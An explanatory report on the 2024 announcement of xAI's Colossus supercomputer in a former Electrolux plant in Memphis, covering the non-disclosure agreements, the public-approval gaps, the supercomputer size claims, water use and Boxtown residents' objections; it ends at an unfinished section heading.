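# The June 2024 announcement of xAI's supercomputer in Memphis

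## What did the Chamber announce on 5 June 2024?

On 5 June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association in Memphis, Tennessee, announced that Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, planned to build "the World's largest supercomputer" in the city. xAI put the machine, which it named Colossus, in an empty oven factory in south-west Memphis, about a mile from the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown, and Musk reported it running by early September. Fortune (2025) called the June news a "surprise announcement", and it surprised the plant's neighbours and most of the city council. The later disputes over air pollution, water, electricity and who in Memphis had a right to a say go back to what officials disclosed and withheld that day.

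### The parties, and what xAI wanted

The Greater Memphis Chamber's press release that day, *VELOCITY MEETS POTENCY* (2024), describes the Chamber as a privately funded nonprofit, dating back to 1838, that leads economic development for the region. Ted Townsend was its president and chief executive. Paul Young was mayor of Memphis, and Lee Harris was mayor of Shelby County, which includes the city. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW) is the city-owned utility; its president, Doug McGowen, answered to a board of commissioners and to the city council. MLGW buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility whose board must approve any new load above 100 megawatts. The Economic Development Growth Engine (EDGE), a joint agency of the city and county, grants tax incentives to companies.

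Musk launched xAI in July 2023 to compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has owned xAI since February 2026 and has renamed it SpaceXAI, but it was still called xAI at the time of the Memphis announcement. Its main product is a chatbot called Grok. In May 2024, according to The Information, a technology news site, Musk told investors that xAI would link 100,000 chips into a single machine, a "gigafactory of compute", to train and run the next version of Grok. The chips were Nvidia H100s, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) that perform many calculations at once. Reuters' *Elon Musk plans xAI supercomputer, The Information reports* (2024) added that Musk wanted the machine running by the fall of 2025 and that xAI might build it with the software company Oracle.

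After the announcement, Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk selects Memphis for ‘world’s largest’ supercomputer site*, quoted a prediction that the machine would also serve Tesla and SpaceX and supply the computing needed to land people on Mars. Morris attributed the remark to a "Thompson" whom the article never introduces, possibly a mistake for Townsend. Musk told investors that the machine's purpose was to train Grok.

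### The press release

The Chamber's release quotes five people, none of whom worked for xAI, and does not mention Musk. Townsend praised the Chamber's staff for lining up solutions and partners "in less than three weeks". Gwyn Fisher, the Chamber's chief economic development officer, called Memphis "the Digital Delta". Young credited people who had "created new and innovative processes to keep up with the pace required", in effect acknowledging that public bodies had changed how they worked to suit the project's timetable. McGowen looked forward to good jobs, more revenue for MLGW and "the cachet of hosting the world's most powerful supercomputer". Harris was pleased that the county's health department and the joint city-county planning office had "played a significant role".

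The Chamber described the project in conditional terms. The supercomputer "would be located" in Memphis, the company "would occupy" a former manufacturing facility, and xAI's commitment was "proposed". In its headline, the Chamber described xAI as working "to make Memphis a new home". The wording was conditional because the project was pending approval by EDGE, TVA and "governing authorities", which the Chamber did not name. EDGE never took the project up, because xAI sought no tax incentives. In ABC24's *'True,' says Elon Musk* (2024), TVA spokesman Scott Brooks said that TVA was still reviewing xAI's proposal and its demand for electricity.

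Other statements were less cautious. The same release referred to a "landmark achievement", and Young wrote in that week's City of Memphis newsletter that the city "will be the home of the world's largest supercomputer". Harris, the county mayor, sounded less certain that anything was settled. On the day of the announcement, he told ABC24 that it was important to bargain hard for "the best deal", and pointed out that Musk was the richest person in the world and Memphis one of its poorer communities. His remarks are surprising because the Chamber was sending out his congratulations the same day. Either Harris thought the terms were still open, or the county government had less control over them than the release implied.

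The release did not give the building's location, xAI's planned spending, the number of jobs, or any figures for electricity or water. The Chamber promised "high quality jobs" after a first phase and possible further investment in later phases, and McGowen referred to supplying utilities for "such a massive project". Within hours, local media reported a figure of up to 150 megawatts of power, which three environmental groups equated that evening with the needs of 100,000 homes.

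### The press conference and the unnamed site

Townsend told reporters that the project was a "multibillion-dollar investment" and that xAI was still working out the exact sum and the number of jobs. According to Quartz, Townsend also said that Musk and xAI had been making plans with Memphis officials since March. When asked where the machine would go, Townsend refused to answer. The NPR reporter Dara Kerr quoted the reason in Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer*: "due to global security concerns, we are not at liberty to identify the location". Reuters had been unable to reach xAI for comment in May. Musk's only comment on the day of the announcement was "True", in reply to a post on X about the news.

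Young publicly backed the deal, but it is unclear whether the mayor spoke at the press conference. The mayor endorsed the project in the release, gave ABC24 a differently worded statement about the city's record of innovation, and claimed a share of the announcement in the newsletter ("We announced..."), while crediting the Chamber's team with leading the effort. The remarks that Quartz and Michigan Public reported from the press conference are all Townsend's.

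Withholding the site's location did very little for security, because the Chamber's own release thanked the building's owners, Phoenix Investors. ABC24 noted that Phoenix owned only a handful of properties in Memphis, including the former Electrolux plant on Paul Lowry Road. By 6:17 the next morning, Phillips (2024), in *The Early Word*, had told readers of The Daily Memphian, a local news site, that xAI planned to build in "the old Electrolux plant". According to Calkins, in *Elon Musk is great news for Memphis*, Townsend, the Chamber's president, had toured the plant with Musk the Saturday before. 3B Media News' *MUSK’S XAI TO BUILD WORLDS LARGEST SUPERCOMPUTER FACILITY IN MEMPHIS* attributed the refusal to disclose the site to a request from the company.

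Officials named the plant later than the press did. Fisher was openly discussing the Electrolux building by the time McGowen briefed the city council, according to WREG, a Memphis television station. The briefing took place on a Tuesday between the announcement and August. MLGW later confirmed the location in an undated fact sheet, *xAi Project Quick Facts*.

### The Electrolux plant

Memphis had already subsidised this building heavily. In December 2010 the Swedish appliance maker Electrolux announced that it would invest $190 million in a Memphis factory, subject to state and local incentives (Area Development, *Electrolux Building $190M Facility in Memphis, Tennessee*, 2010). The package included 800 acres of free land in an industrial park, $40 million from the city and county, another $2 million for incidental costs, and a 15-year abatement of most property tax, according to WREG. The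 state added a $97 million construction grant and $3.1 million for training, according to MLGW (2025).

Reporters at The Commercial Appeal, the city's daily newspaper, spent months investigating the Electrolux deal and put the known subsidies at $188.3 million, or about $152,000 for each of the 1,240 jobs the company had promised. In a summary published by IRE (2011), an association of investigative journalists, they called it the most expensive economic development project in West Tennessee's modern history. They could not find the full cost because the state and TVA refused to disclose exactly what they were paying. The Tri-State Defender reported a lower figure of about $150 million. A writer at the local blog Smart City Memphis recalled that the Chamber had enthusiastically promoted the deal.

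The plant opened in 2014. BloombergQuint's *Electrolux in Memphis, or How Not to Woo a Company* reports that its workforce peaked at a little over 1,100 and was well below 1,000 most of the time. In January 2019, when the plant had about 530 employees, Electrolux announced that it would close it and consolidate production in Springfield, Tennessee. Associated Press' *State* explained that the state had no way to get its money back because its 2010 agreement contained no clawback provision, a clause that obliges a company to repay incentives if it misses its job targets. However, Electrolux volunteered to give up the tax abatement and pay the full rate.

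Production was supposed to stop in 2020 but continued until 30 June 2022. Electrolux then agreed to sell the factory for $61 million and expected a $50 million gain, Evertiq reported. An affiliate of Phoenix Investors had bought it by late December 2023. The purchase covered a 785,000-square-foot building and, according to CommercialSearch's *Phoenix Investors Affiliate Buys 785 KSF Memphis Facility*, another 580 acres of land. With the 217 acres under and around the factory, the total is 797 acres, almost exactly the 800 that Electrolux had received for free.

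So taxpayers had largely financed the manufacturing space when McGowen praised its "adaptive reuse" and "existing utility infrastructure". The building and its utilities mattered to xAI. The site came with heavy power feeds and a cooling tower, and large water and gas mains already ran past it. In NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*, Musk explained that it was "a very nice factory" that "gave us shelter for the computers".

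### The largest investment in Memphis history?

The Chamber claimed in its release that xAI's project was "the city's largest capital investment by a new-to-market company in Memphis history". A new-to-market company is one with no earlier presence in the city, so the comparison excludes every business that was already there, including FedEx, which has its headquarters and main air hub in Memphis.

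Others dropped the qualifier about newcomers almost at once. *Congressman Kustoff Statement on Elon Musk's Historic Investment in Memphis* (2024), issued by his office the same day, called the project "the largest single investment in Memphis' history". The headline of Surrett's *Behind the Musk deal*, in the Daily Memphian, referred to "the largest economic investment in Memphis history". Townsend, the Chamber's president, may have dropped it too. Quartz quoted him as saying at the briefing that the project could one day be the city's "largest multi-billion dollar investment", with no mention of newcomers, although Morris attributed the full, qualified version to him. The Chamber has since adopted a vaguer phrase, "one of the largest investments in Tennessee's history", in *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*.

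The qualified claim is probably true. Electrolux, also a newcomer, invested $190 million in a project that broke local subsidy records. A multibillion-dollar investment would be more than ten times that. Mitsubishi, which Memphis courted in the same period, planned 281 jobs, compared with Electrolux's 1,240. Establishing the broader claim would require comparing xAI's spending with the largest projects of companies and institutions already in the city, and on 5 June neither Kustoff nor the Chamber had a figure for xAI's spending.

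### The two largest supercomputers, times four

Townsend also gave reporters a comparison for the machine's size: combine the two largest supercomputers in the world, "and you multiply that by four". The quoted remark does not specify a measure of size, and the comparison changes considerably depending on which one is used.

The usual reference is the TOP500, a ranking published twice a year. It orders machines by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a huge set of linear equations using precise, 64-bit numbers. Speed is measured in flops, or arithmetic operations per second. A teraflop is a trillion flops, a petaflop a thousand trillion and an exaflop a million trillion. TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) lists two American government machines at the top of the June ranking: Frontier, at Oak Ridge in eastern Tennessee, with 1.206 exaflops, and Aurora, near Chicago, with 1.012. Their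 combined speed is 2.22 exaflops, and four times that is 8.87.

Hardiman and Surrett (2024), in *Other Musk companies could consider Memphis; supercomputer will use 100K Nvidia chips*, confirmed the count of 100,000 two days after the announcement. No machine of that size had taken the test, but a smaller one with the same chips had. Microsoft's Eagle, third on the list, reached 561 petaflops with 14,400 H100s, according to a Microsoft executive quoted by Data Center Dynamics. That is about 39 teraflops per chip, so 100,000 chips would reach roughly 3.9 exaflops, assuming that nothing is lost in scaling up. This is 1.8 times Frontier and Aurora combined, but less than half of what Townsend claimed. To match his figure, xAI would have needed about 228,000 H100s.

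Comparing theoretical peak speeds gives the same result. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 67 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them would reach up to 6.7 exaflops. The two government machines had a combined peak of 3.69 exaflops.

Training a chatbot does not require 64-bit precision, though. AI developers mostly use shorter, less precise numbers, which the H100 processes far faster. A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, measures this kind of mixed-precision work. Aurora scored 10.6 exaflops on it and Frontier 10.2. Nvidia advertises 1,979 teraflops per H100 for 16-bit numbers, but that assumes half the values are zeros the chip can skip. Otherwise the figure is about 990. At that rate, a hundred thousand chips would reach 99 exaflops, or 4.8 times the two machines together. This comparison favors xAI because it sets an advertised maximum against measured results. Eagle got about two-thirds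 of its theoretical peak on Linpack, and a similar loss here would lower the ratio to 3.2. Still, "times four" is roughly right for the kind of computation that matters most for Grok.

By GPU count, xAI's planned supercomputer compares least favorably with Frontier and Aurora combined. Frontier has 37,632 GPUs (HPCwire, 2022) and Aurora has 63,744 (Argonne National Laboratory, *Argonne’s Aurora supercomputer breaks exascale barrier*, 2024). Together they have 101,376, slightly more than xAI planned to install.

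| Measure | Frontier and Aurora combined | 100,000 H100s | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linpack speed, 64-bit | 2.22 exaflops | about 3.9 exaflops (scaled from Eagle) | 1.8 |
| Theoretical peak, 64-bit | 3.69 exaflops | 6.7 exaflops | 1.8 |
| Lower-precision arithmetic for AI | 20.8 exaflops (measured) | about 99 exaflops (theoretical) | 4.8 |
| Number of GPUs | 101,376 | 100,000 | 1.0 |

The simpler claim, "the world's largest supercomputer", is better supported. The planned machine would have exceeded either Frontier or Aurora alone on all these measures. But the TOP500 lists only systems whose owners submit results, and the same Microsoft executive said the company's AI system had already grown "orders of magnitude bigger" than the part of it on the list.

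The number four most likely came from Musk's pitch to investors. The Information reported that Musk promised a machine at least four times the size of the biggest existing GPU clusters, such as Meta's. Meta (2024) had described two new clusters with 24,576 H100s each, so 100,000 is just over four times the size of one cluster, as Musk promised, but only about twice the size of both combined. Townsend used the same multiplier but applied it to a pair of machines instead of one, and to government supercomputers if "largest" meant the top of the public ranking.

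## Who knew beforehand, and what did the non-disclosure agreements do?

Memphis officials and xAI had been talking for almost three months when the Chamber announced the project. On Sunday 10 March 2024, Townsend, the Chamber's president, left the SXSW conference in Austin, Texas, and pitched Memphis to Musk by video from a hotel conference room. According to Surrett, Townsend felt there was only "one shot" and had practised the pitch at least a dozen times.

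### From the first call to the start of work

Musk cared more about finding a building than about which city it was in. In a video that NewsNation reported, he explained that xAI could not put up its own building, so it looked for a vacant factory in good condition. Memphis had rivals, though the Greater Memphis Chamber did not name them when it boasted in its release of rallying partners "faster than any other community". If the "less than three weeks" of work that Townsend praised began with the video call, the Chamber had its partners lined up by the end of March.

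Other evidence also points to March. MLGW told the city council in July that it had learned of xAI in March, according to a speaker whose remarks appear in MLGW's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2024). xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* gives the same month for the company's arrival in the city. An xAI affiliate, CTC Property LLC, was formed in March as well. The Nashville-based affiliate filed for the certificate of occupancy at the Electrolux plant and later sought a 21-year lease on more than 500 acres owned by EDGE, according to a Commercial Appeal story summarised in Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI looking to lease new property in Memphis*.

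The name CTC Property does not suggest a link to Musk or AI, so a neighbour who came across the filing before June would have learned little from it. Concealment was probably not the company's only purpose, because xAI kept using it long after the connection was public. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Local Reporter Neil Strebig on Covering xAI's Expansion in Memphis and Beyond*, Strebig, of The Commercial Appeal, said that CTC bought about 186 acres in the Whitehaven neighbourhood in February 2025. Pallone (2026), a senior Democratic congressman, noted in a letter to Musk that the county health department also issued its July 2025 construction permit to CTC.

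The start date of work at the factory is less clear. In September 2024 Musk wrote on X that Colossus had come online over the Labor Day weekend and that "from start to finish, it was done in 122 days". That weekend ran from 31 August to 2 September, so work would have started between 1 and 3 May, about five weeks before the announcement. By this count, more than a quarter of the build was over when the Chamber announced that the machine "would be located" in Memphis, and Townsend had toured the plant with Musk on 1 June, about a month into the work.

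Other sources give later or earlier dates. MLK50, a nonprofit Memphis newsroom, reported in July that xAI had been setting up the supercomputer "over the last month", which would mean June. Michigan Public also reported that the gas turbines first appeared beside the plant in June. xAI's own date is March. All of these dates can be right if xAI began its dealings in the city in March, crews started on the building in May, and outsiders could see equipment in June. Musk did not define "start", and nobody else has confirmed his figure. He was boasting about speed, which gave him a reason to choose the latest plausible start date, so if early May is wrong, the true date is more likely to be earlier.

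### Who signed, and what they agreed to

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids the signer from revealing what the other party has told them. Forbes first reported that people in Memphis had signed NDAs about xAI. MLGW's spokeswoman then confirmed to NPR, in a September 2024 story carried by Michigan Public, that utility officials briefed on the project had signed them. MLK50 reported that the leaders of the Chamber and MLGW had signed NDAs and cited the privacy of economic development as the reason. Forbes reported in October 2024 that people at a meeting with law enforcement that spring had also signed NDAs.

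Neither MLK50 nor NPR quoted the non-disclosure agreements or named the company on the other side, which could have been xAI, CTC Property or another affiliate. It is also unclear how long the obligations lasted, how many MLGW officials accepted them, or whether McGowen, the utility's president, could have briefed his board without breaking them. The last question matters most because the answer would show whether the agreements prevented MLGW's managers from informing its overseers or the managers chose not to.

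NDAs for other data centers give some idea of what such a contract may contain. Records obtained for *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025, NBC News) show that the agreements can run for years after the initial proposal. Many require a local government to release as little as public records law allows, and to warn the company first so that it has a "reasonable opportunity to prevent disclosure". The Memphis agreements may or may not have had such clauses.

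Townsend's behaviour suggests that the secrecy was strict. The day after touring the plant with Musk, he visited his mother and told her nothing about it. "She's my mom, but we take confidentiality very seriously," he told Calkins. Three days later he was still withholding the address from reporters, so either the non-disclosure agreement still applied after the announcement or the Chamber was honouring a separate request from the company.

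Mayor Young has denied signing an NDA. "I was never asked to sign an NDA, and I didn't," he wrote in a City of Memphis newsletter in June 2025, where he listed the claim that he had signed one among several pieces of "misinformation" about xAI. No published document confirms or contradicts him. If he is right, the NDAs can explain why the Chamber and the utility stayed silent, but not why Young, who knew about the project before the announcement, didn't tell the council.

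### Who was told and who was not

Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the council member whose district contains the plant, learned about xAI from the television news on the evening of 5 June. "One word. Wow," she told NPR. Other council members and community leaders told NPR that they found out that day or the night before. Cooper-Sutton later met representatives of xAI and the Chamber, but in September she still had no concrete answers about how the deal came about or why nobody told the city sooner. She had also asked to meet Musk and was still waiting.

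MLGW formally presented the project to the council on 9 July, almost five weeks after the announcement and, by Musk's count, more than halfway through the build.

It is less clear what MLGW's board knew beforehand. On 17 July Paul Klein, who co-chairs the Memphis chapter of a climate campaign, complained to the commissioners that neither they nor the council had been involved "until near completion". Klein was an outside critic and may not have known what McGowen had told the board in private, but the minutes record no correction from McGowen or any of the four commissioners present. McGowen replied that xAI was moving into an existing building and mostly using existing utility services, and that his staff were working out how to hold a public meeting. Two commissioners' responses would fit a board that was still learning about the project. Mitch Graves asked questions about xAI and TVA's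 involvement, and Cheryl Pesce requested public sessions with special emphasis on Southwest Memphis.

NPR also reported that the June press conference caught environmental agencies off guard. This is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's release, in which Harris, the county mayor, credited the county health department, the local air pollution regulator. Harris did not explain what the department had done. NPR may have meant state or federal agencies, or the health department may have helped with the site without learning how xAI would power it.

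| Group | When it learned of the project | Signed an NDA? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chamber leadership | By 10 March 2024 | Yes, according to MLK50 |
| MLGW management | March | Yes, according to its spokeswoman |
| Mayor Young | Before the announcement, date unknown | He denies it |
| TVA representatives | Before the announcement, date unknown | Unknown |
| County health and planning offices | Before the announcement, date unknown | Unknown |
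| MLGW's board | Disputed; late, according to Klein | Unknown |
| Council members who spoke to NPR | 4 or 5 June | None reported |
| Boxtown residents | 5 June | None reported |

### What reporters could get from public records

After the project became public, requests under the Tennessee Public Records Act revealed some of its details. Within a week of the announcement, Hardiman (2024), in *Where will xAI rank among Memphis water users?*, had used one to establish that xAI could become one of MLGW's five largest customers. The Daily Memphian later obtained copies of the company's electricity bills. Its article *XAI has been slow to pay MLGW* describes late payments, several cutoff notices and arrears that exceeded $400,000 at points in August and November, although MLGW never turned off the power. Strebig told Hendrix that he had also relied heavily on records requests, partly because xAI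 had no media staff in Memphis until about the middle of 2025.

NPR asked MLGW for its seven contracts with xAI. According to MLGW's fact sheet, four are for electricity, one is for water, one is for gas and one is for the use of the utility's gas pipeline. A spokesperson told NPR to file a public records request. NPR did, and the request was refused on the ground that the requester was not a citizen of Tennessee.

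MLGW based that refusal on where the reporter lived, and nothing in NPR's account suggests that it invoked an NDA. So the agreements had their effect mainly before 5 June, when hardly anyone outside the negotiations knew there was anything to ask for. Afterwards, officials could withhold information without being bound by a contract. The Chamber, the mayor's office and EDGE all declined to confirm job numbers to MLK50 despite repeated requests, and Young told NPR that it was "probably best" to leave discussion of future plans to "Elon and his team".

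Kentucky gives companies more protection. Its public records act exempts documents about a business's prospective location until someone has publicly disclosed the company's interest. Kainz reported that officials there used the exemption to refuse requests from a resident and NBC.

### The case for secrecy, and the case against

Business recruiters treat confidentiality as routine. Minnesota Reformer's *Want an AI data center in your city?* reports the defence given by St. Louis County, Minnesota, where three commissioners had signed an NDA. The county argued that a developer needs to find out whether a project is feasible without alerting competitors, and that the public can weigh in on the county's involvement once the developer decides to go ahead. In Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development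 secretary, argued that NDAs let companies bring more people into the discussions, and that without them "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen". Wes Cummins, the chief executive of the data center developer Applied Digital, said in the same report that plans for a new campus can be inside information because his company's shares trade publicly, and that an NDA protects local officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules.

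Cummins's reason does not apply to xAI, which was privately held in 2024. The competitive argument is stronger, since Musk was trying to catch up with other AI companies and the Chamber was trying to beat other cities. But the machine's size and chip type were already public in May, so by then the main secret left to protect was the site. Bourgeois's argument fits Memphis poorly, because nobody used an NDA to bring Cooper-Sutton into the discussions.

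Early secrecy is much easier to defend when the public gets a say later, and this is where Memphis departs most clearly from the usual defence. Residents had no local hearing to look forward to on whether the data center should open, although TVA still had to rule on the larger supply of electricity. The plant already had industrial zoning, and xAI passed up tax incentives and so avoided review by public bodies and elected officials, as ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported with MLK50 in 2025. The Chamber maintained that xAI, as a private business, had no obligation to seek community feedback.

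The objection is even stronger for a public utility, because the people MLGW's managers didn't inform were also its owners and customers. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a nonprofit that campaigns on economic equality, told Kainz that officials are "answerable first to the voters" and not to a company they negotiate with in private. He was talking about elected officials, but utility managers who report to a board and a council are in a similar position.

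According to its fact sheet, MLGW cannot by law refuse service that a customer can reasonably demand and that it can furnish. If so, residents could not have made the utility turn xAI away even if they had known about the project beforehand. But MLGW could set conditions, and it asked the company to cut its electricity use when the grid was under strain. Residents might have wanted to debate those conditions before the machines arrived.

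Kathryn Hoffman, whose environmental group has sued four Minnesota cities over data center projects, told the Minnesota Reformer that city staff might conceivably have to sign an NDA, but she thinks an elected official's signature can become a cover for secret lobbying. By her standard, Memphis looks relatively good, because the known signers worked for a utility and a private association. In practice, the Memphis council was worse off than many councils whose members do sign, because its members had no information about the project to share, even though no NDA prevented them from speaking.

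### How common such agreements are

The Chamber and MLGW were following common practice when they signed NDAs. Kainz reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states for NBC. In most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Five elected officials in different counties said the agreements stopped them from sharing information with constituents. xAI was among six companies that declined to answer or did not respond to questions about the practice. A study led by the sociologist Eric Bonds found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers, and Bonds thinks that is probably an undercount. Reporters in Louisiana found at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, covering data centers and other projects.

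A close parallel is Project Blue, a $3.6 billion proposal from Amazon Web Services in Pima County, Arizona. County officials were under an NDA about it, and the leaders of Tucson, whose city utilities would have supplied the water and power, learned about it late. In Memphis, by contrast, the utility knew about the project while the council did not. Tucson's council also had the power to stop Project Blue and used it after a public outcry.

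A large data center can go ahead without NDAs. West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, signed none for a $10 billion data center now under construction, and posted the water and power agreements, land appraisals and final contract on its website. The parish president, Kenny Havard, would accept an NDA for proprietary information but not for land sales or tax incentives, Michigan Public reported. Despite this openness, residents still worry about noise and water. Google is building a large campus across the river from Memphis in West Memphis, Arkansas, and Strebig told Hendrix that people involved had looked at Memphis and decided to "do the complete opposite".

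Attempts to restrict NDAs have had mixed results. A Minnesota bill to bar local officials from signing them for data centers failed in 2025. Legislators have introduced bans in Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio, and in 2026 Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania prohibited the agencies he oversees from using NDAs on data center projects. Pima County's supervisors voted to require that NDAs end 90 days before any county body votes on a project. None of these measures covers Tennessee. A rule like Pima County's would have done little for Memphis in 2024, because xAI's plan for the Electrolux plant never came before the council for a vote.

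## Did the deal need public approval, and what did local critics say?

xAI opened its data center in Memphis without a vote by any local body. The Electrolux plant stands on land zoned for heavy industry, where many uses need no permission from the city council or the Land Use Control Board, according to Protect Our Aquifer's *xAI Supercomputer*, a web page by a local nonprofit that campaigns to protect the region's groundwater. Memphis also had no real regulations for data centers at the time, as Word In Black's *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk's Data Center Boom* (2026) recalled.

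EDGE had no role either, because xAI did not take tax incentives. Mayor Young told NPR that xAI had "chosen to go the no-incentive route" and would pay its property taxes in full, Michigan Public reported. This was better for taxpayers than the Electrolux deal, but it gave EDGE no chance to ask for guaranteed jobs or neighbourhood benefits in return for incentives.

MLGW said it could not turn xAI away either. In its fact sheet, the utility warned that TVA could cancel Memphis's electricity supply contract if MLGW discriminated between customers. "I was prohibited from denying that access," McGowen told residents in August, according to ABC24's *MLGW answers customer questions on incoming xAI supercomputer facility*. He added that anyone who wanted this changed would need new legislation.

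MLGW had a duty to serve xAI, so it could set conditions on service but not refuse it. xAI wanted 150 megawatts, and the substation beside the plant had 8 megawatts to spare. Before supplying the rest, MLGW could require studies and new equipment, as long as its demands were reasonable and it treated similar customers alike.

The only required vote was by TVA's board, and only for loads above 100 megawatts. According to the slides for MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), the supply would rise to 50 megawatts by 1 August 2024 and to 150 megawatts in 2025. So xAI could start up on 50 megawatts and its own gas turbines while the vote was still pending.

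### The summer's public meetings

On 19 June, two weeks after the announcement, Protect Our Aquifer and its partners sent questions to MLGW's board. *Environmental groups push for transparency around xAI* (Hardiman, 2024) reported that day that environmental groups wanted the utility to slow its approvals. Protect Our Aquifer wrote, on a page updated more than a year later, that it was still waiting for answers.

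Council members got their first formal chance to question McGowen at a committee meeting on 9 July. "This is already here and we don't know anything," Rhonda Logan said, according to Forbes' *Inside Elon Musk's Mad Dash To Build A Giant xAI Supercomputer* (2024). Logan wanted the city to slow down until it understood the project's effects. Pearl Eva Walker told the committee that xAI had to be "a good deal for Memphis", and told Forbes that the city had a history of bad deals.

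Two other council members, Jerri Green and Jeff Warren, were cautiously optimistic. Green expected xAI to build a substation and a greywater plant, which would clean treated wastewater for use in cooling, and then hand both over to the city. These were still verbal pledges, and MLGW told Forbes that there were no contracts for them. Green also said that the council would receive some of the missing details in a closed session.

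Walker also attended the MLGW board meeting on 17 July. She complained that two customers had been unable to get comment cards despite arriving on time, and the chairman let them speak. LaTricea Adams, the founder of the environmental justice group Young, Gifted and Green and a member of a White House advisory council, asked for a public hearing within two weeks where everyone responsible for the project would take questions, according to MLGW's minutes.

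The best evidence of how little the board knew comes from the same meeting. Commissioner Mitch Graves said he "wasn't aware" TVA had to approve anything, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2024), a nonprofit legal group that quoted him from the recording.

The public session took place on 10 August at a college campus in Whitehaven, ten days after the date Adams had requested. Musk had already announced on 22 July that training had begun. Walker hosted the session, and MLGW announced the day before that it was full. McGowen answered questions for two hours. Adams thought MLGW had done its best, but xAI and the county health department had sent nobody. "It's like a ghost," she said of xAI. McGowen could explain pipes and substations but could not speak for the company or for the health department, which regulates air pollution.

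Adams said in MLK50's *Memphis leaders celebrate xAI, but will its burden go unchecked* (2024) that city leaders should have pushed for a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises specific benefits to its neighbours, but that there was still "somewhat of a better path forward". Justin J. Pearson, the area's state representative, opposed the deal outright. He told the Memphis Flyer, a local newspaper, that neither McGowen nor anyone at the Chamber held elected office, and that elected representatives could have told them the community did not want the deal.

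Supporters mostly responded by pointing to the project's potential benefits. Young told NPR that Musk's choice was an endorsement of the city's "get-it-done attitude". When MLK50 asked Townsend, the Chamber's president, about residents' distrust, he said he hoped the "promises and opportunities" would offset their concerns. His answer did not address Adams's objection that nobody had put the promises in a contract.

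### Why Boxtown's history mattered

KeShaun Pearson, the president of Memphis Community Against Pollution, grew up a few miles from the plant. "This is, unfortunately, the same playbook," he told MLK50, comparing xAI's arrival with the proposed Byhalia oil pipeline and with Sterilization Services of Tennessee, whose emissions had polluted the air for decades. In his view, companies kept taking from Southwest Memphis and leaving its residents only the burden.

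Formerly enslaved people founded Boxtown in 1863, according to Word In Black, or just after the Civil War, according to Michigan Public. They later built homes there from leftover railway boxcars. The industrial zone nearby has a steel mill, an oil refinery, a wastewater plant, TVA's Allen gas plant and a closed coal plant where contaminated ash remains a problem. Memphis fails the federal standard for ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog. In 2023, the Allen gas plant alone emitted 236 tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone.

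Michigan Public reported elevated asthma rates in South Memphis and cited a 2020 University of Memphis study that put life expectancy there ten years below that of other parts of the city. Pearson believes pollution contributed to the deaths of both his grandmothers, who died of cancer in their sixties. The area's statistics and one family's history can't show how much of this poor health came from industry and how much from poverty and poor access to medical care. But residents could object without knowing industry's exact share, because they already lived beside several large polluters and xAI was adding gas turbines without an air permit.

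The zoning made this worse because it let heavy industry concentrate near Boxtown and did not require a public vote on new industrial projects. As a result, the residents who lived near the most industry had the least say over whether more was built.

### How much water is a million gallons a day?

xAI's computers shed their heat into a closed loop of chilled water, which a second system cools by evaporation. The second system needs constant refilling. In July 2024 the plant was using only 30,000 gallons a day, but MLGW expected about 1 million at full operation. Forbes reported 1.3 million, and MLGW's highest estimate was 1.5 million.

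Memphis uses roughly 150 million gallons a day, so xAI's 1.3 million would add 0.9%, which supporters could call a small amount. Protect Our Aquifer told NPR that 1 million gallons was about 3% of the total capacity of the local wellfield. Both figures are right, but the first is a share of the whole city's use and the second is a share of what one of MLGW's ten wellfields can pump. The 3% implies a capacity of some 33 million gallons a day, of which xAI's 1.3 million would be about 4%.

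The citywide figure is the relevant one for anyone worried about running out of water. The Memphis Sand Aquifer holds about 57 trillion gallons, according to the Memphis Flyer. At 1.3 million gallons a day, xAI alone would take about 120,000 years to empty it, even without rain to refill it.

Contamination is a local problem, though. The water for xAI comes from the Davis Wellfield, which also supplies drinking water to Southwest Memphis. University of Memphis researchers have found large quantities of arsenic in the shallow groundwater above it, and gaps in the clay that separates this groundwater from the main aquifer. Heavier pumping could pull the arsenic down into the aquifer. Daniel Larson, who directs the university's groundwater research center, told the Memphis Flyer that he was concerned about the quality of the water, not the quantity. Nobody knows how much extra arsenic would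 move if a million gallons were pumped each day, and MLK50 described the risk as understudied. MLGW promised in its fact sheet that there would be "no impact on the availability of water to other customers", which may be true but doesn't address the risk from arsenic.

The forecast has been fairly accurate. In March 2026 MLGW sold the company more than 25 million gallons, according to the Memphis Flyer, which works out at a little over 800,000 gallons a day.

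Sarah Houston, the executive director of Protect Our Aquifer, thought xAI's arrival might even benefit the aquifer. Her group had long campaigned for a greywater plant, partly because TVA was cooling its Allen gas plant with drinking water. MLGW was now planning one that could replace up to 10 million gallons of aquifer water a day, several times what xAI would use. Houston told the MLGW board that xAI could be an excellent catalyst for the greywater plant, but she wanted TVA to commit formally to using it and the public to be involved in the contract.

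MLGW had also persuaded xAI to buy metered water instead of applying to drill its own wells, an arrangement Houston supported. But xAI could use aquifer water until a greywater plant opened, and Memphis authorities told Forbes that they had not made the data center's permits depend on finishing one. Kathy Niter, a resident at the Whitehaven meeting, thought xAI should not start operating until the plant worked.

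### The argument over MLGW's charter

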